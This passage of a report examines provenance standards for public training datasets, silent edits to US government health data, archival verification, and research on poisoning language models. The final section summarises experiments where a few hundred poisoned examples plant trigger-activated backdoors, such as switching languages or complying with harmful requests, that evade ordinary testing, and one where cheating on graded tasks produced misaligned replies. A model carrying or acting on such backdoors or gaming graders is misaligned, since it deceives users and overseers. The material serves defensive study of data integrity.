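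W3C's *Data Catalog Vocabulary (DCAT)* (2024) distinguishes a dataset from its "distributions", the files in which it is available. A rainfall table offered as a spreadsheet and as plain text is one dataset with two distributions, and each can have its own hash. A platform that reformats agencies' tables could list the original file and its own version as separate distributions.

DCAT can also link each version of a dataset to the previous one and mark a version as withdrawn or replaced. It uses terms from PROV to describe the history behind a version. Most of this is optional, so a catalogue can follow the standard and still include little about how the data was produced.

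In the standard, W3C tells publishers to supply a hash by a separate route from the data, and warns that a hash in a catalogue gives little assurance unless the catalogue entry is protected.

### Croissant: a description that training software can read

Croissant is a format for describing machine-learning datasets. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains it and published version 1.1 on 29 January 2026. A Croissant description is a small text file that lists the dataset's files and explains what each column contains. Common training programs can use this description to load the data directly, which gives publishers a reason to write one.

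MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every dataset description to include a name, licence, creator and publication date, among other fields. Provenance is optional and uses PROV's terms. A publisher can attach it to the whole dataset, one file, one column or a single value. For example, each label in a collection of images can point to the person who wrote it. MLCommons' example of this includes each labeller's gender and age, so a detailed provenance record can itself contain personal data.

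Croissant can also express conditions of use, such as "non-commercial use only", in standard codes. These conditions have an effect only if the downloader's software reads them and its owner chooses to comply. MLCommons (2026) therefore overstates what a text file can do when it describes the format as an "active enforcer" of such rules in automated workflows.

File hashes are optional but strongly recommended, except for files that the publisher still expects to update. The specification gives the example of share prices stored in one file per year. If the current year is 2023, the publisher should give hashes for the 2000 to 2022 files and wait until 2024 to add one for 2023. Adding new daily prices should not change the dataset's version number.

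This avoids false alarms, but it leaves the newest data unprotected. Two developers who download "version 1.0.0" a week apart can receive different files, and neither can tell an ordinary update from tampering. The specification's other example avoids this problem by writing each day's data to a new file that never changes. Agencies that publish daily crop prices or river levels could do the same and give a hash for every file.

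MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) extends Croissant with fields for how people collected and labelled the data, what biases it has and which sensitive attributes it includes. Most of these fields hold free text. None is specifically for the de-identification method, so a publisher would have to describe it under a broader heading such as preprocessing.

### The Data & Trust Alliance and OASIS

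Members of the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, wanted to know before paying for a dataset whether they could lawfully use it. The consortium's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) proposed eight standards covering source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, date, data type, method of generation and intended use. Each dataset would also have a unique identifier for its provenance record.

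Version 1.0.0 condensed the eight standards into three and, according to CMS Critic, included more specific questions about privacy-enhancing technologies. These include masking names and adding statistical noise. A developer assessing a file labelled "anonymised" needs to know which method the publisher used, because some are far easier to reverse than others.

The work then moved to OASIS, an organisation that develops open technical standards. In March 2025, OASIS (2025) announced a new committee backed by companies including Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. The committee approved its first draft in May 2026 with six votes, one more than it needed. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened the draft to public comment until 12 June. A government that adopts the draft at this stage should expect the fields to change.

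### SPDX, CycloneDX and C2PA

SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX, and OWASP, a software security foundation, leads CycloneDX. Both formats now cover datasets, so a developer can list a model's training data in the same inventory as its software.

SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has a dataset profile with fields for the collection process, preprocessing, known biases and the anonymisation method. CycloneDX added support for datasets in 2023 and has fields for the data's owners, its custodians and a description of any sensitive content. A CycloneDX document can also contain its own digital signature.

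The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes the specification behind "Content Credentials", which applies to single media files. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record to a photograph, video or sound file, and later programs can add their edits to the record. The NSA and its partners recommend these credentials for tracking the origin of media, but caution that they do not establish whether the content is true.

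The table compares the standards on five questions. A field's presence means only that a publisher can supply the information.

| Standard | Source | Transformations | Licence and consent | De-identification method | Is the record signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | Yes | Yes, in detail | No core field | Only as a general activity | Not by default |
| DCAT 3 | Yes | Through PROV terms | Licence and conditions of use | No dedicated field | Not by default |
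| Croissant 1.1 | Creator required, origin optional | Optional, through PROV terms | Licence required, use codes optional | Free text in the extension | Not required |
| Data & Trust Alliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not among the original eight standards |
| SPDX 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Licence | Yes | With a separate signature |
| CycloneDX | Yes | Yes | Licence | Free text | Optional |
| C2PA | Device or software, and source files | Edits that the software records | Optional | Only as an edit | Always |

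C2PA is the only one of these standards that always requires a signature, but it has no dedicated field for the de-identification method. The standards that have such a field rely on other tools for signing. A state data platform would therefore need to combine at least two standards, for example by signing a Croissant description together with the files it covers.

### A speech dataset from ministry to platform

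Suppose a ministry pays field workers to record 800 Konkani speakers describing pictures. They make 40,000 recordings. A contractor discards 6,000 because of background noise, silences spoken names in 1,500 of the remaining 34,000, then transcribes all 34,000 and uploads the recordings to a state platform.

In PROV's terms, the raw collection, the cleaned collection and the uploaded release are entities, and recording, cleaning and uploading are activities. The ministry, the contractor and the platform are agents, and the contractor acts on the ministry's behalf. A useful record would contain the statements below.

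| Statement in the record | Can a downloader verify it? |
|---|---|
| The ministry published this release on a stated date | Yes, if the ministry signed it and a public log shows the time |
| The release has 34,000 files with these hashes | Yes, by counting and hashing them |
| The speech is Konkani and the transcripts are accurate | Partly, if a fluent speaker checks a sample |
| Field workers recorded 800 people in 12 named villages | No, this rests on the ministry's word |
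| Every speaker agreed to the use of their voice for AI training | The wording of the consent form, if published, but not that everyone signed it |
| The licence allows commercial use | The text of the licence, but not the ministry's right to grant it |
| The contractor discarded 6,000 recordings, all for noise | No, this rests on the contractor's word |
| The contractor silenced every spoken name | A search may find a missed name, but cannot prove that none remain |

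A downloader can fully verify only the first two statements. For the statements about consent and names, which matter most to the speakers, the downloader has to rely on people they have never met.

The ministry could make the contractor's statements easier to check by hashing all 40,000 raw recordings and signing the hashes before handing the recordings over. The raw files contain names, so the ministry could not publish them, but it could let an auditor see them. If the contractor left 32,500 recordings untouched, their hashes would match the originals, and the auditor could concentrate on the 1,500 altered recordings and the 6,000 discarded ones. Listening to a sample of the discarded recordings would show whether they were really noisy or whether the contractor had discarded a dialect that was hard to transcribe.

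This works only if the contractor keeps the original audio format. Converting every file to a lower sampling rate, a common step in preparing speech data, would change all 34,000 hashes. The contractor should therefore save and hash the edited files in the original format before converting them, and record the conversion as a separate step.

Each party should also sign its own statements. If the ministry signs the whole record, it appears to vouch for cleaning that it may never have inspected. With separate signatures, a developer who finds a spoken name knows that the contractor made the false statement and can look for other datasets the same contractor cleaned.

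### How complete the records are in practice

MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions, including those on Hugging Face and Kaggle. These sites can generate descriptions automatically from information they already hold, so the total partly reflects decisions by a few large hosts. The total does not measure how many publishers filled in the optional provenance fields.

Many government data portals run on CKAN, an open-source program for data catalogues. CKAN's *Croissant ML* describes an add-on that publishes each catalogue entry in Croissant format. Portal operators can switch it on for the whole catalogue at once. But if an agency never recorded how it cleaned a table, the Croissant description will not include that information.

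Dataset documentation is often incomplete in practice. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every section the site suggests, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. A speech collection for a small language is more likely to resemble the second group, since few people will download it. The study measured only whether publishers filled in the sections, so it could not establish whether what they wrote was true.

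Errors are common even in basic fields. Longpre and colleagues (2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins in an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of datasets and had error rates above 50%. A licence is among the easiest facts to record because the original publisher usually states it somewhere. Details of consent or cleaning, which may exist only in a contractor's files, are probably missing or wrong more often.

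In the United States, a new national standard has been slow to reach the people who must use it. Federal agencies must by law describe their data assets to data.gov, and the new US profile of DCAT came out in May 2026, according to the Data Foundation's *From Card Catalogs to AI*. Six months later, the *DCAT-US 3 Schedule, Maintenance, and Release Plan* still listed support in data.gov's inventory tool as planned for the winter. The catalogue's completeness is a separate problem. In *Data.gov*, a report for Congress, Stuessy and Brass (2026) raise the issue of how transparently agencies decide which data to include.

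### What the law requires

The US requirement covers data catalogues and applies whether or not anyone trains a model on the data. Rules about training data mostly apply to the model's developer instead.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, companies list the names of large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data used for a given medium such as text. They can describe smaller ones in general terms. The template does not require hashes or version numbers, so a reader might learn from the summary that a company used a certain state dataset but not which release.

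Most local models may be exempt even from this. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand hours of speech uses far less. The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets public benefits. Developers of these systems must document where the data came from and how they cleaned it, but the documents go to regulators rather than the public.

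California's training-data law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a summary of their datasets. The summary can be high-level, but it must cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether the data include personal information and whether anyone cleaned or modified them. The law expressly counts fine-tuning as a modification that can trigger this duty.

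China asks developers to keep evidence of how they obtained their data. Official requirements for generative AI services, issued in February 2024, call for a licence or authorisation for open-source data, collection records for data a company gathers itself, and a valid contract for data it buys. A national standard on the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data, formally recommended rather than compulsory, took effect in November 2025.

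India relies on guidance from its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, which in July 2025 extended its advice on software bills of materials to AI. The extended advice includes an inventory that covers a model's datasets as well as its software. A public body could make such an inventory a condition of buying a model. Developers would then have a commercial reason to record which AIKosh release they used, and the platform's voluntary and unverified links do not give them one.

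### Records that disappear when datasets merge

Developers seldom train on a single dataset. Suppose a developer combines the ministry's 34,000 recordings with two other Konkani collections, removes duplicates and shuffles the result. The record for the merged file might correctly list only its three sources. If the ministry later withdraws 200 recordings because the speakers had not consented, the developer could not use that list to find them in the merged file.

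To do so, the developer needs a source label on every recording. Croissant supports this level of detail, and Gan and Ghodsi's tests suggest that such labels need not take up much space. Keeping the labels attached is harder, because every program that filters, splits or converts the data has to copy them. The labels are lost if even one script writes out only the audio and transcripts.

Removing duplicates can also erase licence and consent information. If the same recording appears in two collections under different licences, the deduplication program keeps one copy and usually discards the other along with its record. The remaining record may show the looser licence or omit a consent condition that applied to the discarded copy. Keeping both records with the remaining file would let a lawyer resolve the conflict later.

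C2PA credentials are also easy to lose. They are stored inside the media file or beside it, and many programs remove them when converting the file. Speech models train on numbers computed from the sound, so the credentials are usually gone before training starts. A developer who wants to rely on them should check them when the files arrive and copy the results into the dataset's own record.

### Well-formed records that are wrong

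MLCommons expects machine-readable provenance records to let auditors trace a dataset through every person and processing step, which nobody could do by hand across thousands of datasets. A structured statement is also easier to challenge than a vague description on a web page, because a named party has committed to a date, a source and a method.

But software can check a record's form much more easily than its truth, and even honest experts make mistakes. The opening example in Croissant's own specification gives two files SHA-256 hashes of 32 characters each. A real SHA-256 hash has 64, so neither file could pass the check. Another example is meant to permit general research but contains the code for health and medical research. In the extension's sample record for satellite images of burned land, the collection type field contains the size of the images instead of an entry such as "Direct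 measurement".

These errors are harmless because they appear only in documentation, but some are harder to detect than others. A program could catch the short hashes by counting characters. The wrong research code is harder to catch because it is a valid code with the correct name beside it, so only someone who knew the intended policy would notice. The misplaced image sizes are in a free-text field that accepts anything.

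Lying in a provenance record is much easier than forging a signature. A contributor who plants 50 altered recordings in the Konkani collection can describe them as field recordings from a named village, complete the rest of the record and sign it with a genuine key. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, argues that ordinary security measures such as encryption and access controls do not address poisoned training data, which requires filtering the data itself. He also advises developers to investigate their suppliers, and a provenance record helps by naming them.

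The NSA and its partners suggest that buyers require a formal certificate stating that a dataset contains no data known to be compromised. This gives the supplier a reason to check the data and lets the buyer hold the supplier responsible if problems emerge later. But a supplier who has never tested the data can truthfully sign the certificate, because it covers only known problems. A better certificate would list the supplier's tests and their results, so that a developer could repeat the tests.

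*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to tie a dataset's record more closely to a model. It binds a list of sources, processing steps and licences to a mathematical proof of how a developer fine-tuned the model. The proof would show if the developer trained on something outside the list, but it would not detect numbers that were already false when the developer received them, as when a ministry counted 300 people but recorded 800.

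## The case for checking the state that publishes the data

A government agency can change its own data after publishing it. If the agency signs its datasets, the altered version will also have a valid signature, so checking the signature will not reveal that an earlier file of the same name was different. Researchers and librarians who have tracked changes to American government data since 2025 therefore want people outside the government to keep and compare copies.

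The case for checking the state that publishes the data does not depend on officials acting in bad faith. An official who fixes a typing error and one who hides an embarrassing figure both replace one file with another, and someone who sees only the new file cannot tell which happened.

### Silent edits to American health data

On 5 March 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs edited a table of veterans' 2021 health-care use. It renamed a column from "gender" to "sex" and made the same change in the dataset's title and description. The department had not changed the dataset since publishing it in 2022, and on 1 May the public change log was still empty. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), published in The Lancet in July, opens with this case and then measures how common such edits were.

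*Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms* (Dolan, 2025) describes the method. The researchers searched the data catalogues of Veterans Affairs, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Health and Human Services for every entry with a modification date between 20 January and 25 March 2025. They removed duplicates and any dataset that an agency refreshes at least monthly, which left 232 datasets. For each one they found an older copy, usually in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. They used a word processor to highlight every difference in wording, judged by hand whether the difference was substantial, and looked for a notice in the dataset's change log.

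The table gives the main results, which Mather (2025), in *July 3 Article in the Lancet*, quotes from the study.

| Finding | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially altered | 114 | 49% of the 232 |
| "Gender" replaced with "sex" | 106 | 93% of the 114 |
| Change to column headers or categories | 89 | 78% of the 114 |
| Change to descriptions or tags | 25 | 22% of the 114 |
| Any notice of the change | 15 | 13% of the 114 |

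The agencies altered 99 datasets without telling users. Some edits changed terms other than "gender". In four datasets, "social determinants of health" became "non medical factors", according to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (2025). The pace also rose, from 4% of the changes in late January to 72% in March.

The agencies did not explain the edits. Freilich and Kesselheim suggest that officials may have been complying with a presidential order of 20 January 2025, which required agencies to remove messages promoting "gender ideology". In a quarter of the altered datasets (about 28), the new wording made the description more consistent, because the agency had used both "gender" and "sex" for the same data. An agency could reasonably defend those edits as corrections.

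The 49% figure applies only to datasets that agencies had modified during those nine weeks, not to all federal health data. Many datasets had no archived copy, and the ones that did may not be typical. The researchers could not examine earlier periods in the same way, so they could not tell whether silent edits were rarer under previous governments.

The most important limitation for anyone training a model is that the researchers compared only words. Galvin (2025) notes in *Trump officials ‘secretly’ changed US health data in ‘gender ideology’ crackdown* that it is unclear whether the agencies changed any numbers.

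### Datasets that vanished, returned or stopped

Agencies also removed whole datasets. *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government* (Freilich, Price and Kesselheim, New England Journal of Medicine, 2025) reports that the number of CDC datasets online fell from 1,519 on 21 January 2025 to 1,316 on 11 February, a loss of 203, or 13%.

Some of the removed data came back changed. A table of heart-disease deaths by county disappeared on 31 January and returned on 10 February with "gender" replaced by "sex". A developer who found the link broken and tried again two weeks later would have downloaded a different file without knowing it. The CDC restored another dataset, an index of communities' vulnerability to disasters, only after a court order.

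A follow-up study in January 2026 looked for databases that the CDC had stopped updating. The researchers reviewed more than 1,300 databases in the agency's catalogue in October 2025 and identified 82 that it had been updating at least monthly, according to Scimex's *Under the Trump Administration, US health data collection is faltering*. The CDC had paused 38 of them without explanation, most of them about vaccination. NBC News' *Dozens of CDC databases aren’t being updated* (2026) adds that 34 had received no new entries for six months.

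Hashes and signatures cannot detect a pause in updates, because the unchanged file still passes every check as its contents go out of date. The American College of Physicians' *Nearly half of CDC surveillance databases have halted updates* summarises the researchers' proposal that each database should display whether its updates are current, the reason for any pause, the date of the next expected update and the conditions for resuming.

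The total number of removed datasets is uncertain. Marcum, a former senior statistician at the White House budget office, reviewed the disruptions of 2025 and early 2026 in *The Integrity of Public Access to Federal Data* (2026). Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions* reports that he estimated 3,000 to 4,000 datasets had been removed, and that volunteers had saved some of them.

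Marcum is sceptical of a cruder measure, the dataset total on data.gov's front page, which moved by a few thousand in early 2025 and alarmed the press. In an interview, Library Innovation Lab's *Libraries and Public Access to Federal Data* (2026), he explains that when an agency grouped five datasets into one collection, the site used to count only the collection, so the total dropped by four although nobody had removed anything. The total can also hide losses. Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026) notes that an agency could replace some datasets with an equal number of others without changing the total. To find out what changed, someone has to compare individual datasets with earlier copies.

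### What such edits could do to a model

None of these studies trained a model on the altered data, so any effect on fine-tuning is an inference from how training works.

Suppose a developer turns a health survey into questions and answers to fine-tune a public health assistant, and a program writes each question using the column's header. The survey asked 1,000 people about their gender, and ten gave an answer that differs from their sex in official records. If the agency renames the column "sex" without changing the values, the program will produce ten wrong training examples. A test of average accuracy would probably miss them because they are only 1% of the total, but they include everyone in the group the survey question was designed to identify.

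If a developer mixed old and new copies, the same figures would appear under both headers, and training would push the model to treat the two words as interchangeable. The model might then answer a question about one with figures about the other. But where the column had always recorded sex, the new header would make the training examples more accurate.

The renaming would hardly affect other models. A program that predicts illness from numbers would give the same results if it finds its columns by position. If it finds them by name, it would stop with an error, which would at least alert the developer. A language model's initial training data also contains both words many times, and a few relabelled tables may not change what the model learned from it.

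Removing a dataset or pausing its updates could do more damage than renaming its columns. A model fine-tuned on a vaccination table that was last updated in spring 2025 might present those rates as current. If a table has been removed, the developer may replace it with a less reliable source.

A researcher could measure the effect by fine-tuning one copy of a model on archived tables and another on the altered ones, then comparing their answers. This is possible only if someone kept the old tables. Publishers would make the comparison easier by following the consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. Because modifying data can introduce bias, publishers should describe every modification and the reason for it, and ideally offer the unmodified data as well.

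### The Harvard archive of data.gov

The Library Innovation Lab, part of the Harvard Law School Library, has built the most complete working solution so far. The lab had long saved web pages that courts and law journals cite, and it learned from this work that government documents often change or disappear (*Preserving Public U.S. Federal Data*, 2025).

The Library Innovation Lab released its copy of data.gov on 6 February 2025. It put the size at more than 311,000 datasets and 16 terabytes, and said it would add daily updates. The lab had begun downloading on 19 November 2024, two months before the change of government, so the archive holds earlier versions of many datasets that agencies may since have edited.

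Each time the lab downloads a dataset, it stores the result as a new numbered version (v1, v2 and so on) and keeps the old ones. It packs each version in BagIt, a standard folder layout that Kunze, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)*, defined for storing and moving digital files. Library Innovation Lab's *bag-nabit*, the documentation for the lab's packaging program, explains how the parts of a package fit together:

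1. The program downloads the files and saves the headers of each web request and response, which record technical details of the exchange with the government's server.
2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of every file and writes the hashes in a list.
3. It hashes that list and writes the result in a second, much shorter list.
4. The lab signs the second list.
5. An outside service adds a signed timestamp to the lab's signature.

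The two lists work like a small hash tree. A forger who changed one digit in an archived spreadsheet would have to change both lists to match, and the lab's signature would then fail verification.

The lab signs packages with the kinds of certificate that organisations use for websites, email and documents, so anyone can check a package with common software, even after the archive has closed. Several institutions can also sign the same package.

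The signature and timestamp prove that the lab vouched for these exact files by a certain date. If the lab is honest and its download worked, the files match what the government's server sent. The saved headers are evidence of this but not proof, because the lab's program writes them and the government does not sign them. A dishonest archivist could alter a table before signing it.

Having several archives reduces the need to trust any one of them. Molly Hardy, who leads the lab's public data project, points out that paper government records were nearly impossible to forge because so many genuine copies existed. If Harvard, the Internet Archive and a foreign university all recorded the same hash for a table in the same week, a forger would have to corrupt all three.

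The lab's signature, like any signature, cannot establish that the data were right. According to the Library Innovation Lab, the archive collects only files that data.gov links to directly, so a dataset whose entry leads to an ordinary web page needs separate treatment. If an agency changes a file and then changes it back between two downloads, the archive will not record the edit.

Someone must also compare the copies once they are kept. Freilich and Kesselheim did this by hand, which would be impractical for 311,000 datasets. The Library Innovation Lab's *Binoc* describes a program the lab wrote to do it. Given two or more copies of a dataset, the program lists what changed and separates clerical changes, such as reordered columns, from substantive ones, such as new rows.

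Users decide which changes count as substantive. Of the 114 alterations from 2025 in the Lancet study, 89 were to column headers or categories. A user might reasonably class a renamed column as clerical because the values below it stay the same, but doing so could hide many of those alterations.

Observers can sometimes learn of a change before it happens. American agencies must ask the White House budget office before they change survey questions, and the monitoring group dataindex.us follows these requests. Library Innovation Lab's *An Automated Data Monitoring Toolkit and the AI Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) describes a toolkit that the group is now working on with the Harvard lab. It will let people choose datasets and follow both the files and outside signs of change.

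### The state's reasons for changing data

Agencies have good reasons to edit what they publish, and sometimes a duty to. American law lets people affected by wrong information ask an agency to correct it, and guidance from 2019 gives the agency 120 days to respond. An agency that finds it has unlawfully published something, such as a table that identifies patients, must withdraw it. Officials must also follow lawful directives from elected leaders, who may legitimately decide which terms the government uses.

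According to the Data Rescue Project, Marcum concluded that most of the 2025 cuts to data infrastructure were probably legal, despite their unprecedented speed and scope. However, a court ordered agencies to restore some of the data.

Many disappearances have innocent causes. Marcum describes agencies that broke every link when they moved their systems to a new server. Agencies may also take a copy off a website as long as they keep the official record. The Congressional Research Service reports that 95–98% of federal records are temporary, so the government expects to discard them eventually.

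Old copies can also do harm. If an agency corrects a table of safe pesticide doses and a mirror keeps serving the old one, a developer could train a farm-advice model on the wrong doses. The agency answers to courts and voters for its data, while a volunteer archive has no comparable duty to pass on corrections.

These are strong reasons to let agencies change data, but they do not justify doing so without notice. American law requires agencies to give adequate notice when they substantially modify or end a significant information product, but the rules for individual datasets are weak. According to the Congressional Research Service, the open data law covers how agencies add datasets to the national catalogue but not how they remove them, and it does not require agencies to keep earlier versions. Agencies report corrections only once a year, so an agency can fix a table months before it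 has to tell anyone.

Data.gov has a similar weakness. Its entries include a hash, but the site keeps no history of earlier hashes, so users can compare their copy only with the version the agency offers today. A developer whose older copy fails the check cannot tell whether the agency corrected an error or hid something. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require agencies to keep every version of a public dataset available until its scheduled destruction.

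### Telling a correction from a concealed edit

A platform can make honest corrections easy to recognise by keeping a signed change log, using outside witnesses and retaining old versions. Each log entry would give the hashes of the old and new files, what changed, the reason, the responsible official and the date.

The platform's software should create a change-log entry whenever a file's hash changes, so the official only has to fill in the reason. The Veterans Affairs dataset had a change log, but it stayed empty after the edit. With an automatic entry, users would have seen that the table had changed and that nobody had explained why.

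The agency could still rewrite its own log, so the design needs witnesses, which are outside organisations that regularly save the log and the hashes of the datasets. At 32 bytes each, hashes for the 311,000 datasets in the Harvard archive would take up only about 10 megabytes. Someone outside the agency also has to keep the old files to show what changed.

Suppose a rainfall dataset gives 12 mm for a district where the gauge recorded 112 mm. The table below compares correcting that figure openly with less honest ways of changing it.

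| What the agency does | What its log contains | What a comparison with outside copies finds |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects 12 mm to 112 mm and explains why | Both hashes and the reason | One changed figure, as the entry states |
| Renames a column without explanation | Both hashes and a blank reason | The renamed column |
| Renames a column and calls the change "formatting" | Both hashes and a misleading reason | A change of meaning that contradicts the entry |
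| Replaces the file and deletes the log entry | No mention of the change | An older file and log that conflict with the current ones |
| Publishes a false figure from the start | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |

The design fails in the last case because there is no earlier, correct version to compare the data with. It also offers less protection if the witnesses depend on the government for money or permission to operate, so at least one should be in another country. Relying on a single outside archive is also risky. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics worry the Internet Archive has become a single point of failure for government web pages.

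Old versions that contain personal data need different treatment, because every extra copy repeats the disclosure. The platform could delete the file but keep a log entry of the withdrawal and the reason for it.

India's AIKosh keeps a version history, but only the operator controls it. Users must log in to download data, so a web crawler cannot collect copies the way the Internet Archive does for American agencies. A university with a registered account could provide an independent check by recording the hashes of open datasets and keeping copies where the licence allows.

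An unexplained change may be harmless, since a quarter of the altered datasets in the Lancet study became more consistent. A developer who finds one should compare the two versions, ask the publisher about any difference that affects the model, and keep training on the older version until the publisher answers. If the difference might be an urgent safety correction, it would be better to leave out the disputed rows.

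## The case that authentic data can still corrupt a model

Signatures, logs and outside archives do not stop an approved contributor from uploading harmful data. The platform would sign the files, log the version and deliver the data unaltered, and a developer who ran all the recommended checks would find nothing wrong. People who worry most about such contributors therefore consider custody the lesser problem.

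Hershkovitz (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. A conventional cyberattack usually requires access to a protected system, but a poisoner may only need to leave corrupted material where developers are likely to collect it. A state data platform suits this because it exists to distribute training data, and developers may examine a file from a government site less closely than one from a stranger.

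The argument depends on how much bad data it takes to damage a model. Few contributors could supply a tenth of a model's training data, but experiments published since 2025 found that far less is enough.

### How few documents it takes

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even that share is more text than an attacker could practically supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch.

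The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the main runs, each was trained on about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

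The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

Gibberish is easy to notice, so the team also tried a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They used a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

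### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Developers mostly use state datasets for fine-tuning, which takes much less data than pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each combination five times. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and increasing the clean data a hundredfold had little effect.

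They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public service. A backdoor that switched answers into German passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to their results. These imply that enlarging a dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only about three for Llama and five for GPT-3.5. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact figures matter less than how slowly that number grows.

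There is no fixed number of poisoned examples below which a model is safe. When the team changed how strongly each training example adjusted GPT-3.5's weights, the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed 80% of the time ranged from 20 to 90. GPT-3.5 also needed more examples than Llama to learn the harmful-request backdoor. The researchers could not establish why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning.

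Ordinary testing would not have exposed these backdoors. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those that included it. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 75%, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples. Fine-tuning had damaged both models, since the original scored 95%. But a developer choosing between the two fine-tuned models on that test would have picked the poisoned one.

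### What further clean training does

Training on clean data after the poisoning can weaken a backdoor. In the partly trained model, additional clean text slowly reduced how often the trigger produced German. In Llama, about 100,000 clean examples reduced the harmful-request backdoor's success rate to close to zero.

Targeted training worked with far less data. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 models that had learned to switch into German and trained them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. But the developer must know which behaviour to correct, and someone who downloaded a poisoned dataset in good faith usually does not.

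Given these results, training on the least trusted dataset first and the best-checked one last would probably help, but it does not reliably remove backdoors. In one comparison, a backdoor learned from only 20 early examples partly survived the clean training that followed. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

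### When clean data strengthens the poison

In those experiments, extra clean data either made little difference or weakened the backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where extra clean data strengthened it.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists, never replied in German, even to prompts that mentioned Michael. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that an ordinary copy had written for other users. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture replied in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

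Longer training did not explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4.0% of replies. When the team kept the dataset at 30,000 lists, German replies peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and fell to zero when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned.

Lists of numbers can pass a language from one model to another. Earlier research had shown that one model's output can transmit a trait to another model through patterns people do not notice, provided both started from the same weights. This matters for platforms that host machine-written data, because a developer might fine-tune the same model that produced the dataset.

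Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in tests that did not depend on this hidden transmission between models. In one test, 600 examples paired requests from Michael with outdated bird names from an 1838 American book. The 20,000 clean examples paired other users' requests with names from the same book that are still current. Another test paired answers that cheated on graded tasks with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. The last test used a small program that reads handwritten digits. The poisoned images had a white patch in one corner and were wrongly labeled "7".

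| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Poisoned examples without clean ones | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | German replies when the prompt mentioned Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names | Replies in a 19th-century persona when the prompt mentioned Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks | Misaligned replies under the grading instruction | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Other digits with the patch that the program read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

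The cheating result is the most worrying because the misaligned replies came in answer to general questions unrelated to the graded tasks. The untrained model gave misaligned replies 4.3% of the time. Training on a mixture of only 970 examples, a fifth of them poisoned, raised the rate to 15.7%, so this effect does not require a large dataset. When an ordinary instruction replaced the one about grading, the rate was only 4.5%.

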